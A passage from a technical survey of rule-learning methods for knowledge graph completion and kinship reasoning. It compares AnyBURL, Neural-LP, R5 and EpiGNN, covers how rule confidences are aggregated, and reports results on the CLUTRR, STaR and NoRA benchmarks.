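A rule's confidence also depends on how cases are counted. Since Carl is Ann's brother and Ann is Carl's sister, the rule brother(X, Z) ← brother(X, Y) ∧ sister(Y, Z) would make Carl his own brother, and every such case would count as an error. Current versions of AnyBURL avoid this by requiring different variables to stand for different entities. *Rule-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, a 2025 tutorial by Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, describes another correction, this time to sampling. Exact counting is slow on large graphs,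 so AnyBURL estimates confidence from a sample. An early version explored everything reachable from one starting point before moving on. If it passed through a hub such as the United States, most of the sample could come from that hub, and the confidence would mainly reflect cases involving the United States. The current version takes a new random route for each case.

AnyBURL repeats this loop for as long as the user allows, which is why it is called "anytime". The 2019 version moves on to longer rules once 99% of the rules it finds in a one-second round are already known. The newer version searches for rules of several lengths in parallel and gives more computing time to the kinds of path that have recently produced good rules. By default it keeps any rule that makes at least two correct predictions.

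AMIE, an older program, searches in the opposite direction, starting from a general rule and adding conditions, as FOIL does. It searches systematically, so it finds every rule that meets its thresholds, whereas AnyBURL may miss some. However, a systematic search can take much longer. On YAGO3-10, a graph with about a million facts, AMIE produced 224 rules in 23 seconds with its default settings, and AnyBURL produced 738,000 in 100 seconds. According to Betz and colleagues, most of the difference comes from rules with constants, which AMIE leaves out by default. When they included these rules, AMIE did not finish within 24 hours on any of their three large graphs.

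### Learning weights for rules

Neural-LP, which Fan Yang, Zhilin Yang and William Cohen presented in 2017, chooses rules by arithmetic. It represents each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every entity, with a 1 wherever the fact holds and a 0 elsewhere. M_brother then has a 1 in Carl's row and Ann's column, and M_mother has a 1 in Ann's row and Bob's column. The product M_brother M_mother has a 1 in Carl's row and Bob's column, because matrix multiplication adds up the connections through every possible person in between. Multiplying the matrices therefore applies a path rule.

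To learn which matrices to multiply, Neural-LP uses a weighted mixture of all relations at each step. For two steps the scores are

S = ( Σ_k a_k M_k ) ( Σ_k b_k M_k )

where the weights a_k of the first step add up to 1, and so do the weights b_k of the second. If the first step gives *brother* a weight of 0.9 and the second gives *mother* 0.8, Carl's score as Bob's uncle is 0.72. Training raises the scores of correct answers by shifting weight towards the relations that lead to them. Three steps with 474 options each need only 1,422 weights, although they stand for 106 million possible bodies. A small recurrent network produces the weights from the relation in question. A further set of weights lets a step start from any earlier result, so that rules can be shorter than the maximum length.

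The drawback of this saving is that the two steps choose their relations separately, so the model can also give weight to wrong rules. An uncle can be a mother's brother or an aunt's husband. To cover both, the first step might give 0.5 each to *brother* and *husband*, and the second 0.5 each to *mother* and *aunt*. The product contains four rules with a weight of 0.25 each, including "husband, mother", which makes Bob's father his uncle.

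DRUM, a successor from 2019, adds up several products, each with its own weights:

S = Σ_l Π_t ( Σ_k a_l,t,k M_k )

Here l indexes the products and t indexes the steps. With two products, one can put all its weight on "brother, mother" and the other on "husband, aunt", which removes the unwanted combinations. DRUM handles shorter rules by adding a dummy relation that links every entity to itself.

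A rule is read off either model by multiplying the weights of the rule's relations. The model, however, adds up paths, so an answer connected to the question through ten people scores ten times as high as an answer connected through one, whereas a logical rule either holds or doesn't. This is one reason the rules read off such a model can differ from its predictions.

*Neural theorem provers*, from the same year as Neural-LP, work backwards from the question and make the matching of symbols gradual. An ordinary prover can apply a rule about *mother* only to facts that contain exactly that word. A neural theorem prover has a vector for each symbol and compares vectors, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1. Its rules come from a template such as

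r_1(X, Z) ← r_2(X, Y) ∧ r_3(Y, Z)

in which r_1, r_2 and r_3 are vectors to be learned. To prove uncle(Carl, Bob), the prover compares r_1 with the vector for *uncle*, say with a similarity of 0.9. It then looks for facts that fit the body. Brother(Carl, Ann) matches r_2 with 0.8 and mother(Ann, Bob) matches r_3 with 0.95. The proof gets the score of its weakest match, 0.8, and the best proof determines the answer. Training on this fact moves r_2 and the vector for *brother* closer together. Afterwards one can read off a rule by replacing each learned vector with the nearest relation.

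The method is slow because the prover tries every rule on every goal. *Conditional theorem provers* (CTP), from 2020, instead build a rule to suit each goal. A learned function takes the vector for *uncle* and outputs vectors for the relations to look for, ideally close to those for *brother* and *mother*. The function can be a linear map, a choice among the known relation vectors by attention, or a lookup in a learned memory. Lu and colleagues, whose R5 competes with CTP, object that somebody still has to choose the depth of the templates, and that deeper templates need more parameters.

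### Shortening a path move by move

R5 learns its table of relation pairs instead of weights. During training, it has to discover the table's entries and learn which pair on a path to replace first.

Two components make that choice. A neural network, the *policy value network*, receives features of each pair on the path, such as how often it occurs, whether the table already has an entry for it and that entry's score. It outputs a probability for each pair and an estimate of how well the reduction will end. *Monte Carlo tree search*, a look-ahead method used in chess and Go programs, then uses these outputs to try out sequences of replacements and pick the next pair. The reward is 1 if the path ends in the right relation and −1 if it ends in a wrong one. The network learns to predict these rewards and to imitate the search's choices.

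The table is empty at first, so R5 can pick a pair of relations without knowing which relation it implies. R5 then uses an *invented relation*, a placeholder with no meaning yet. Suppose that, in the training data, Carl is Dora's great-uncle and the path between them is brother, mother, father.

1. The search picks "brother, mother". The table has no entry for it, so R5 takes an unused placeholder, u1, and stores (brother, mother) → u1. The path is now u1, father.
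2. One pair is left, and the table has no entry for it either. R5 stores (u1, father) → u2, and the path is reduced to u2.
3. Since u2 is a placeholder, the reward is 0. But the training data give the right answer, so R5 replaces u2 with *great-uncle* throughout the table. Lu and colleagues call this step *backtrack rewriting*. The second entry becomes (u1, father) → great-uncle.
4. A later example has the path brother, mother and the answer *uncle*. The table gives u1, so R5 replaces u1 with *uncle* everywhere, including in the bodies of other rules.

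The table now contains (brother, mother) → uncle and (uncle, father) → great-uncle, both real kinship rules. R5 sorts the examples by path length in its first pass through the data, so it usually processes two-hop paths before longer ones.

Because R5 also stores wrong rules, it gives every rule a score. Storing a new rule incurs a small penalty, which is larger if the rule's body contains a placeholder. Reusing a rule that consists only of real relations earns the largest bonus. If a path ends in the wrong relation, every rule used on it gets a penalty. The scores of unused rules slowly fall, and R5 deletes any rule whose score drops below a threshold.

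The table stores only one result per pair, which can be a problem when a pair is ambiguous. In a worked example from CLUTRR, R5 infers that the aunt of a man's daughter is his sister, but she could equally be his wife's sister. R5 also has no answer when it finds no entry for a pair or ends with a placeholder, which happened for 9%, 26% and 43% of the test questions on three synthetic datasets. A vector model always outputs a relation, even if it has learned nothing relevant.

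NCRL (neural compositional rule learning, 2023) also shortens a path piece by piece. It scores short windows of neighbouring relations, picks one window, and replaces it with a weighted blend of relation vectors. It needs no rewards or tree search, because it trains by comparing the last remaining vector with the relation that closes the path. To obtain rules, one feeds in chains of relations and records which rule heads score highest. Unlike in R5, an intermediate step in NCRL can be a blend of two relations, but such a step does not correspond to one readable rule.

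### Learning how to find rules

All these programs start again for every new set of relations, so training R5 on kinship doesn't help it with proteins. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, tries to train the search for rules once, for use on all later datasets. The resulting Neural Rule Inducer takes a table of yes-or-no attributes and outputs a formula such as "fever and cough, or chills and body aches" for flu. Instead of the attributes' names, it receives statistics such as how often an attribute is true among the positive cases and among the negative ones, and how strongly it coincides with other attributes. Two attributes can have the same statistics but be true of different patients, so a second component processes the individual cases. Phua trained the network only on random formulas.

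On new random formulas with twelve attributes, the network recovered an equivalent formula in 99.5% of cases when the true formula had a single condition, but in 24% when it had four alternatives of three conditions each. Its predictions were still 85–100% correct at every level of difficulty. Many different formulas agree on almost all the cases in a small table, so a readable rule that predicts well may still be the wrong one. On 14 real datasets, the formulas averaged 70% accuracy without retraining, 13 points below the best method trained on each dataset.

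The Neural Rule Inducer cannot yet express the uncle rule, which needs variables for three people. Phua leaves relations to future work.

### When several rules support one answer

To answer uncle(?, Bob), AnyBURL applies each rule with *uncle* in its head once to the facts in the graph and does not use the conclusions as input for further rules. R5 uses each result in the next lookup. AnyBURL therefore cannot follow a chain of ten hops unless it has learned a rule with a ten-step body.

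A popular answer may have support from hundreds of rules, and the program has to turn their confidences into one score. Suppose two rules suggest that Marta speaks English. One has a confidence of 0.7 and applies because she lives in London. The other has a confidence of 0.6 and applies because she lives in the UK. Taking the best rule gives 0.7. The main alternative is *noisy-or*, which treats the rules as independent chances of being right, so that the answer is wrong only if both fail:

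1 − (1 − 0.7)(1 − 0.6) = 1 − 0.3 · 0.4 = 0.88

The two rules are not independent, because everybody in London lives in the UK. If the 0.7 comes from 70 English speakers among 100 Londoners, then both rules apply to all 100, and 70 of them speak English, not 88. The second rule is a weaker version of the first, and the error grows as more such versions are added. Ten versions of one rule, each with a confidence of 0.3, combine to 0.97, which ranks their answer above one that a single rule supports with 0.9.

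*On the Aggregation of Rules for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) proves that noisy-or gives the correct probability if the rules are independent of each other. Betz and colleagues report that taking the best rule is correct if the rules are as strongly correlated as their confidences allow. They conclude that noisy-or tends to score too high and the best rule too low. But the true probability can also be higher than both scores. In another of their examples, 5% of players born in Germany play for the national team, and 30% of Bayern Munich's players do. For a player who fits both rules, noisy-or gives 0.34. If half of Bayern's players were born abroad and none of those played for Germany, the true share among the German-born half would be 60%. This share can't be calculated from the confidences alone, because it depends on how the two groups overlap.

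Adding more logic doesn't solve the problem. Betz and colleagues added the rule that people who live in London live in the UK to ProbLog, a programming language for reasoning with uncertain rules, and the result was exactly the noisy-or value. The graph already contained the fact that Marta lives in the UK, so the additional rule did not change the result.

AnyBURL ranks candidates by their best rule and breaks ties by the second best, then the third, and so on. When Meilicke and colleagues switched to noisy-or, the share of queries with the correct answer ranked first fell by 25.5 percentage points on FB15k, the Freebase subset that Bordes and colleagues used, but by only about one point on FB15k-237. FB15k contains many relations that nearly duplicate or reverse each other, so several rules there express the same regularity.

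Applying noisy-or to only the five best rules is a compromise. On FB15k-237, Betz and colleagues obtained an MRR of 0.331 with the best-rule ranking, 0.329 with noisy-or over all rules and 0.348 with noisy-or over the top five, all from the same rule list. Learning a weight for each rule and adding up the weights of the rules that apply raised the MRR to 0.365 with a somewhat smaller list. Learned weights can account for overlap, because rules that always apply together share the weight. The rule list therefore only partly determines the system's answers, and explaining why it ranks one candidate above another also requires the formula and, in the learned versions, the weights.

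### What the designer decides beforehand

Every rule learner searches only for rules in a form its designer has chosen. It cannot find regularities that don't fit that form.

| Learner | Shape of the rules | Longest body | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | Every variable occurs at least twice | 2 by default | Off by default |
| AnyBURL | Paths | 3 by default, 1 for most rules with constants | Yes |
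| Neural-LP, DRUM | Paths | Number of steps, set in advance | No |
| CTP | Set by the template | Limited by the template's depth | Depends on the template |
| R5 | Pairs of relations, applied repeatedly | No fixed limit | No |

A rule's shape matters even for kinship. To conclude that a son of Bob's grandmother is Bob's uncle, you have to know that someone else is Bob's father, and no single chain of relations from the man to Bob can express that. FOIL's definition of an arch also falls outside all the path formats, because it requires that two blocks do *not* touch.

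Memory use grows quickly as the maximum length rises. When Lu and colleagues ran RNNLogic, another neural rule learner, on a synthetic dataset with 12 relations to predict, it needed more than 130 GB of memory for bodies of up to six relations. R5 avoids this growth because a longer path only requires more lookups in the same table. R5's designer still decides how many placeholders it may use, and Lu and colleagues allowed 50.

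Constants make rules more specific and often improve predictions, but they weaken an advantage that rule learners have over models with entity vectors, which is that their rules can apply to graphs with different entities. A rule about Bob's uncles is useless in a graph without Bob. Some of AnyBURL's rules with constants don't involve reasoning over the graph at all. One kind has an empty body and predicts English for every question about which language somebody speaks, because English is the most common answer. Ranking scores count a correct answer from such a rule as much as one from a chain of facts.

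Constants also lengthen the list. For FB15k-237, AnyBURL learned about 5.1 million rules from 272,115 training facts, or nearly 19 rules per fact. A reader can look up and check the rules that support a particular answer, but can't read the whole list to find out what the program has learned about the graph.

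## Can each kind of model solve longer chains than it was trained on?

There is no list of correct rules for checking the five million that AnyBURL learned from Freebase. CLUTRR's program, however, works out every answer from the same 62 rules, so it is clear what a model should learn. To find out whether a model has learned those rules, researchers train it on short chains of facts and test it on longer ones.

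### Making the questions

Sinha and colleagues begin with a random family graph that contains every relation the kinship rules imply. Their program picks one fact as the answer, say uncle(Carl, Bob), and uses *backward chaining*, which means going from the head of a rule to its body. It applies the uncle rule to replace the answer with brother(Carl, Ann) and mother(Ann, Bob). It then expands one of these facts in the same way, for instance by replacing mother(Ann, Bob) with mother(Ann, Eve) and sister(Eve, Bob). The program continues until it has the desired number of facts, whereas an ordinary prover would stop once it had a proof. The model must then infer *uncle* from those facts.

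Models train on chains of two and three hops, or of two to four, with 5,000 stories for each length, and are tested on chains of up to ten hops. Sinha and colleagues also hold out a tenth of the possible combinations of three or more relations, but none of the two-hop combinations, because those are the rules themselves.

A ten-hop chain takes nine replacements, each using a rule that the two-hop training stories illustrate, so a model that has learned those rules needs no new ones. Memorising whole chains is impractical because the number of possible chains grows quickly with length. CLUTRR has 58 possible chains of two relations and 236 of three. If the number kept quadrupling with each hop, there would be nearly four million chains of ten.

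Falling accuracy on longer chains doesn't prove that a model lacks the rules. Crowd workers presumably knew what relations like "uncle" mean, but with a time limit they got more than 70% of the questions right on chains of up to three facts and only 40–50% on chains of four to six. Trained annotators with unlimited time got every question right.

A solver can also get stuck because most neighbouring pairs of relations on a path have no entry in the table. Twenty relations form 400 ordered pairs, and 62 rules cover at most 62 of them. In an example from Khalid and Schockaert, the path from a person to a great-aunt runs through father, father, brother, daughter, brother and mother. A model that combines relations strictly in order from the start has to pass through *great-cousin*, which may not appear in its training data. A model that first combines the last five relations into *aunt* needs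 only the rule that a father's aunt is a great-aunt.

Occasional errors alone would lower accuracy on longer chains. If a model gets each replacement right with the same probability, independently of the others, its accuracy at ten hops should be the cube of its accuracy at four, because a four-hop chain takes three replacements and a ten-hop chain takes nine. A model that scores .98 at four hops should therefore score about .94 at ten.

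### Results on family graphs

Lu and colleagues tested R5 on the graphs behind the stories and copied the figures for the other models from the paper that introduced CTP, *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020). The table shows some of their results as the share of correct answers, with the spread over repeated runs.

| Model | Trained on 2–3 hops, tested on 4 | 7 | 10 | Trained on 2–4 hops, tested on 5 | 10 |
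|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R5 | .98 ± .02 | .96 ± .05 | .97 ± .03 | .99 ± .02 | .98 ± .03 |
| CTP (linear version) | .98 ± .02 | .96 ± .04 | .89 ± .07 | .99 ± .02 | .95 ± .04 |
| GNTP | .49 ± .18 | .37 ± .21 | .31 ± .22 | .68 ± .28 | .52 ± .32 |
| CNN | .95 ± .02 | .80 ± .05 | .70 ± .08 | 1.0 ± .00 | .92 ± .04 |
| LSTM | .98 ± .04 | .87 ± .04 | .75 ± .09 | .98 ± .03 | .78 ± .11 |
| GAT | .91 ± .02 | .56 ± .04 | .45 ± .06 | .99 ± .00 | .68 ± .02 |
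| GCN | .84 ± .03 | .47 ± .04 | .39 ± .02 | .94 ± .03 | .41 ± .04 |

R5, CTP and GNTP are rule learners, and the rest compute with vectors. The GCN is a graph network that uses fixed weights for neighbours instead of learned attention. The LSTM and the CNN (convolutional neural network) are sequence models that take the graph as a list of facts. The LSTM processes the list from start to end, and the CNN processes short windows of it.

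If these models had learned the rules and only occasionally misapplied one, the GAT's accuracy would fall from .91 at four hops to about .75 at ten, but it falls to .45. The GCN would reach .59 but reaches .39, and the LSTM would reach .94 but reaches .75. Choosing the settings of such baselines on nine-hop graphs instead of three-hop graphs did not stop the decline. The linear CTP's .89 is roughly what occasional mistakes would produce, given the spread in its results, and R5 shows no decline.

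The GAT's accuracy stays at about .55 from six to nine hops. That is far above guessing, but a model could reach it by counting generations, without learning kinship rules. The graphs in the CTP experiments use nine relation labels without gender: child, grandchild, child-in-law, nephew or niece, the reverse of each of these, and sibling. Each label spans a fixed number of generations, so adding up the generations along a path, in any order, gives the difference between the two people. A difference of zero leaves only *sibling*, a difference of two leaves one label in each direction, and a difference of one leaves three in each direction. If all nine answers were equally common, a model that counted generations and then guessed among the remaining labels would be right 5/9 of the time, or 56%. These scores don't establish whether the GAT does anything like this, but they are no evidence that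 it applies kinship rules to long chains.

Although GNTP is a rule learner, it has the lowest score in every column of the table except the last, where only the GCN does worse. GNTP is a faster version of the neural theorem prover that considers only the few best-matching facts and rules for each goal. In the CTP experiments, all three CTP variants fitted the training stories almost perfectly within 300 steps, while GNTP never did, even after careful tuning. GNTP therefore had trouble in training, before it was tested on longer chains, so a model with a suitable format for rules can still fail to find the right ones. The paper suggests that GNTP is hard to train because the rules it ignores have no chance to improve.

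After training on two to four hops, the plain CNN scores .92 at ten hops, about as well as two of the three CTP variants (.90 and .91). After training on only two and three hops, it scores .70. The two-hop stories already include every rule, so the 22-point gain from adding four-hop stories shows that the CNN had not learned the rules from the shorter stories in a form it could apply repeatedly. R5 gains one point from the same change. Similar accuracy under both kinds of training is therefore better evidence that a model has learned a general rule than one high score at ten hops.

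The Edge Transformer, which keeps a vector for every pair of people, depends even more on seeing four-hop chains in training. Bergen and colleagues report 92.1% accuracy at ten hops after training on two to four hops, but 58.1% after training on two and three, even though they generated a larger training set for the second case (35,000 stories instead of 15,000). They also changed the model so that the message for Carl and Bob contained only how Carl relates to Ann, and not how Ann relates to Bob. Accuracy at ten hops then fell from 92.1% to 75.2% with the longer training chains, and from 58.1% to 30.7% with the shorter ones. Combining both relations clearly helps, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns a step it can repeat on longer chains.

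Extra facts can lower a model's accuracy even when the chain stays the same length. Sinha and colleagues trained a GAT on clean chains of two and three hops, and it answered every test question of the same kind correctly. When they added irrelevant facts to the test stories, accuracy fell to .80 if the new facts had no connection to the chain, to .51 if they branched off it, and to .24 if they formed a second, longer route between people on it. These averages vary a lot between runs, with spreads of .15 to .20. A mother's brother is an uncle however many other relatives the story mentions, so this GAT did not reliably apply the rules it seemed to follow. When Sinha and colleagues included the same kind of extra facts in training, accuracy rose to between .93 and .98.

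### Vector models that stay accurate

Some vector models hardly decline on longer chains. Trained on two to four hops, EpiGNN scores .99 at five hops and .98 at ten, level with R5, and NCRL scores .97 at ten. Other graph networks that Khalid and Schockaert ran on the same split decline much more. Between five and ten hops, R-GCN falls from .97 to .45 and NBFNet from .83 to .53. NBFNet's recursion resembles a weighted path rule, but that evidently isn't enough to maintain its accuracy on longer chains.

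Khalid and Schockaert removed parts of EpiGNN one at a time to find out what makes the difference. Average accuracy over four to ten hops dropped from .99 to .36 without the constraint that each vector is a probability distribution, and to .29 when a small network followed by component-wise multiplication replaced the learned composition table. Both variants had trained on four-hop chains, and their averages are too low for them to have mastered even that length, so these two tests show what EpiGNN needs to learn the task at all. Removing the second run, which starts from the other end of the chain, is more informative about length. The average was still .94, but accuracy at ten hops fell to .82. This fits the great-aunt example, where a model that can only work from one end sometimes has to go through a relation it doesn't know.

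Mohsenvand's attention layer learns its rules from two-hop stories alone, then applies the frozen rule table repeatedly to solve longer ones. It answers every graph story of five to ten relations correctly. Out of 1,048 stories, it gets only nine wrong, all short ones for which CLUTRR's own rules derive two different relations. Mohsenvand reached this design after scoring four earlier versions on the test stories, because the validation stories contained only the training lengths and did not reveal the problem with longer stories.

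The first of those earlier versions switched on all 8,000 rules possible with twenty relations and got 6.7% of the stories right. The second learned the 62 true rules plus 58 to 72 others, and scored 97.5–98.8% when trained on two to four hops. When trained on two and three hops, it learned a similar number of extra rules but scored about 80%. A third version, with 89 to 111 extra rules, scored between 47% and 63%. A model can therefore score 98% on chains of up to ten hops with a rule table that is about half wrong, because many wrong rules rarely affect an answer. The final version's table contained exactly the right 62 rules in all six runs, which is stronger evidence than its perfect score because the design was chosen partly using the test stories.

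Ten hops is also not very long. Mohsenvand compared his layer with a conventional one, which passes continuous values from step to step, on questions about who is older than whom. Both were trained on contexts of up to 16 facts and were perfect at that size, so a test that stopped there would not have distinguished them. With 256 facts, the conventional layer fell to 71%, and its errors were on the long chains.

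### From stories instead of graphs

The results above come from graphs, but CLUTRR was originally a reading test, and its stories are harder than its graphs. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 short passages for chains of up to three facts, and the program joins these passages to make longer stories. In the first experiments, models that read the text did much worse than the GAT, which was given the graph. The text models caught up when the same passages appeared in training and testing, so most of the gap came from reading unfamiliar wording rather than from combining relations.

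Large language models also compute with vectors, but they can write out intermediate steps in words. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Reason Popper-ly*, asked five of them to reason step by step. GPT-5.4's score fell from 89% on chains of two or three hops to 60% on chains of eight to ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 87% to 57%. The three small models, with about three or four billion parameters, scored between 14% and 19% on the longest chains. Although all five could describe family relations fluently, none applied them reliably over long chains.

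Chen and Ma then checked the models' written steps against a table of kinship compositions. Whenever a model combined two relations wrongly, their program corrected that step and had the model redo the rest. Accuracy on eight to ten hops rose to 75% for GPT-5.4 and 71% for Sonnet, and the small models gained 24 to 48 points. This suggests that wrong combinations, rather than misreading, caused a good part of the decline. The table came from a rule learner applied to the models' own reasoning, but Chen and Ma checked it against CLUTRR's rules and added the missing entries, so the gain shows how much a correct table helps rather than how well the rule learner performed.

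Another version used the language model only to extract the facts and left all the reasoning to the table. On short chains, this worked about as well as correcting the steps, but on long chains it was clearly worse. With GPT-5.4 it reached 70% on eight to ten hops. A single wrong or missing fact can break a chain, and longer stories leave more room for such errors.

Mohsenvand's layer has the same difficulty with text. He combined it with a frozen open language model of seven billion parameters, which extracts the relation between each pair of people mentioned near each other. The language model identifies 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also assigns a relation to 31% of the pairs that the story doesn't relate. When the layer treats these relations as yes-or-no facts, it gets only 34.6% of the stories right, about the same as the language model alone (33.3%). Accuracy rises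 to 56.5% when the layer uses the language model's probabilities and chooses the most probable derivation. The layer chains relations perfectly on graphs, so the remaining errors come from extracting the relations from text.

Training a small part of the reader on the answers alone raised accuracy further, to 64.6%. But the trained reader named at most 79% of the stated relations correctly, fewer than before. It had begun to use some relation names as codes with different meanings, which the unchanged rule table happened to turn into right answers.

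For comparison, Mohsenvand cites scores on the same stories of 57.6–61.9% for GPT-4o, 67.7% when expert-written rules are applied to what GPT-4o extracts from the text, and 73.2% for GPT-5 without such help. These figures probably understate what current models can do. He also gave the newer GPT-6 Astra 128 questions that required carrying out textbook algorithms, such as finding shortest paths, on inputs of 16 or 64 items, and it answered 127 exactly. That test involves many steps but no family stories, so it is better evidence of following a long procedure than of reading CLUTRR.

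Some answers that CLUTRR marks wrong may be reasonable. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) points out that some of the benchmark's questions have more than one possible answer in real families, for example because a relative could be a step-parent or an in-law. After the paper excludes four ambiguous compositions of relations, the kinship rules give the official answer to 2,306 of the remaining 2,307 questions. But only 330 of these can be answered without assuming that two children of the same parent are full siblings, and all 330 are two-hop questions. A language model that allows for half-siblings could therefore be marked wrong on longer chains. A model that learns from CLUTRR's graphs can avoid this problem because it sees only the benchmark's simplified families.

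## What happens when the answer depends on facts off the path?

CLUTRR's program builds each question by repeatedly replacing one fact with two, so the facts behind an answer always form a single chain between the two people. GraphLog, the collection of synthetic rule sets on which Sinha and colleagues tested E-GAT, has the same property. Das and colleagues point out that several of the most successful models assume this property. Two newer benchmarks, STaR and NoRA, contain questions that no single chain can answer.

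### Why one chain is usually enough

Khalid and Schockaert proved that path rules never need more than one path through a graph, because the two facts in a rule's body share a middle person. For example, great-uncle(Carl, Dora) follows from uncle(Carl, Bob) and father(Bob, Dora). The uncle fact is itself derived from two facts that share Ann, so those two can replace it. Repeating this until only given facts remain leaves one chain from Carl to Dora. A solver then only has to find the right path and shorten it.

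R5 and NCRL do only these two jobs, so a fact that branches off the path never enters the calculation. This is an advantage on CLUTRR. Extra facts that branched off the chain roughly halved the accuracy of Sinha and colleagues' GAT, but they can't affect a model that never receives them. However, the designers of R5 and NCRL built in this restriction, so the models did not learn from data that such facts are irrelevant.

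Some methods for language models now take a similar approach. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a system that turns a text into a graph, picks out the paths relevant to the question and reasons over them.

### Several paths, each with part of the answer

In CLUTRR, two neighbouring relations usually combine into one. Relations in space and time often leave several possibilities open. *STaR*, a benchmark that Khalid and Schockaert helped to create, uses two standard systems of such relations. The first, RCC-8, has eight relations between regions: separate, touching, partly overlapping, equal, inside and reaching the edge, inside without reaching the edge, and the reverse of the last two. The second, Allen's Interval Algebra, has thirteen relations between periods of time, such as "before" and "during". The rules have the form

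s_1(X, Z) ∨ … ∨ s_k(X, Z) ← r_1(X, Y) ∧ r_2(Y, Z)

where ∨ means "or". Such a rule is called *disjunctive*. *Constraints* add that no two of the relations can hold between the same pair.

One of Khalid and Schockaert's examples, with places instead of letters, has two paths from a garden to a park:

- The garden touches a pond, and the pond lies well inside the park. So the garden either partly overlaps the park or lies inside it.
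- The garden contains a lawn that reaches the garden's edge, and the lawn partly overlaps the park. So the garden either partly overlaps the park or contains it.

Only "partly overlaps" is possible on both paths, so that is the answer, although neither path settles it alone.

R5 can't record even the first of these conclusions, because its table stores one result per pair of relations. NCRL relies on a single path. According to Khalid and Schockaert, CTP can't represent the constraint that exactly one of the eight relations holds, which the last step requires.

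Disjunctive rules are also harder in principle. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (2025), which tests language models on STaR, notes that reasoning with ordinary if-then rules takes polynomial time, whereas disjunctive rules with constraints make the problem NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method for the general case. The relations in STaR are an exception. A procedure called *algebraic closure* keeps, for every pair of entities, the set of relations that are still possible. A given fact narrows its pair to one relation, and all other pairs start with the full set. The procedure then refines each pair (e, f) through every third entity g:

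X_ef ← X_ef ∩ (X_eg ◇ X_gf)

Here X_eg ◇ X_gf is the set of all relations that the rules allow for some combination of a relation in X_eg with one in X_gf. The procedure stops when no set shrinks further.

Khalid and Schockaert designed EpiGNN as a learnable approximation of this procedure. Probability vectors replace the sets, a learned composition table replaces the rules, and taking the minimum replaces intersection. They prove that, with suitable parameters, EpiGNN infers exactly what algebraic closure infers when closure is also limited to tracking relations to one fixed entity.

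Khalid and Schockaert trained the models on graphs with one to three short paths and tested them on paths of up to nine hops. EpiGNN with the minimum did best, averaging .96 on the spatial questions and scoring .80 on the hardest ones, which had three paths of nine hops. The Edge Transformer also did well on the spatial questions but fell behind on the hardest. The rule learners mostly failed, partly because they were slow. The paper counts R5 and CTP as zero from five hops on, where inference took more than 30 minutes.

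EpiGNN's success depends heavily on its resemblance to algebraic closure. Removing the composition table ruined its accuracy on CLUTRR and cut its average on spatial problems to .13, about what guessing among eight relations would give. Combining messages by multiplying them worked better on CLUTRR and GraphLog, where one path is enough, while taking their minimum worked better on STaR. EpiGNN learned to compose spatial relations from examples, but the idea that several paths can each rule out some answers was built into its architecture.

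### A person on no path

In STaR, the evidence still comes from paths between the two regions. Das and colleagues built NoRA (Non-Path Reasoning with Ambiguous Facts) to drop this assumption too. In Das and colleagues' introductory example, Ann is Todd's maternal aunt, and showing this requires a fact about Wes, who has no daughters and who lies on no path between Ann and Todd. The following story works in this way:

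- Ann is Kim's sister.
- Kim is Todd's parent.
- Kim is married to Lee.
- Lee is a child of Wes.
- Wes has no daughters.

The only path from Ann to Todd is "sister, parent". It shows that Ann is Todd's aunt, but not on which side, because the story doesn't give Kim's gender. Since Wes has no daughters, Lee must be a man. If every married couple in this world consists of a man and a woman, Kim is a woman and therefore Todd's mother, which makes Ann his maternal aunt. If Wes instead had no sons, Lee would be a woman, Kim a man and Ann a paternal aunt. The path is the same in both stories, so a model that receives only the path must give the same answer to both and will get at least one wrong.

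A longer chain that goes up to Wes and back down doesn't solve the problem, because a path rule can't require the chain to go down through the same child it came up through. If Wes has a second son, Max, the same chain of relations also leads from Ann to Max's children, even though she is not their aunt.

NoRA has 284 *world rules*, which are the same for every story. 194 are if-then rules, such as that schoolmates are underage, and the other 90 are constraints, such as that an underage person can't be a parent. To check that the rules match common sense, Das and colleagues gave the body of each one to OpenAI's language model o4-mini and asked what follows. Its answers matched 96% of the rules. Each story contains 20 to 50 people and places and 30 to 75 randomly chosen facts. The models receive the stories as graphs and have to learn the rules from examples. For each pair of entities they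 must name every relation that follows, so the full answer for Ann and Todd is both "aunt" and "maternal aunt".

Some stories include ambiguous facts. In one, John is Mary's child and Eve's schoolmate, and he lives in Rome. Mary's colleague Bob lives in either Paris or Rome. John is underage because he has a schoolmate, and underage children live where their parents live, so Mary lives in Rome. Colleagues live in the same place, so Bob lives there too, and a constraint against living in two places rules out Paris. Eve is the child of either Ann or Paul, and the other facts don't determine which. A relation counts as correct only if it holds in every reading of the story that satisfies the constraints, so the correct answer for Eve and Ann is no relation.

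Das and colleagues measure the difficulty of a question in four ways:

- *Reasoning depth* is the smallest number of rule applications that leads to the answer or, for an impossible reading, to a contradiction. The hardest reading counts.
- *Reasoning width* is the number of different derivations needed to cover all readings, including those that end in a contradiction.
- *Backtrack load* is the number of steps in a derivation divided by the number of entities in it.
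- *Off-path edge count* is the number of facts in a derivation that lie on no direct path between the two entities.

The story about Ann and Todd has an off-path edge count of three: the marriage, Lee's parentage and the fact that Wes has no daughters, which NoRA's graphs encode as an arrow from Wes to himself. Its backtrack load is low. If we count one step each for Lee's gender, Kim's gender, Kim being Todd's mother and Ann being his maternal aunt, there are four steps for five people, or 0.8. A plain chain of five people takes three steps to shorten, so its load is 0.6.

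A high backtrack load can occur without any off-path facts. Suppose Ram and Irfan are schoolmates and Lola is Ram's parent. To show that Irfan lives in the same place as Lola, a solver needs the schoolmate fact twice, first to establish that Ram is underage and so lives with Lola, and then to place Irfan where Ram lives. In a simplified version of the rules, this takes six steps for three people, which is a load of 2. A learner that stored the whole inference as one rule, "a schoolmate's parent lives in the same place", would need only one step. Depth and backtrack load therefore depend on how Das and colleagues wrote the rules, as they acknowledge, whereas the off-path count does not.

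### What the models did on NoRA

The training questions have a depth of at most six, a width of at most five, a backtrack load of at most 1.5 and at most two off-path facts. Each harder test set exceeds one of these limits. The table shows the share of questions for which a model predicted exactly the right set of relations.

| Model | Same difficulty as training | More depth | More width | More backtracking | Three or more off-path facts |
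|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Transformer (multi-edge) | .900 | .493 | .790 | .785 | .037 |
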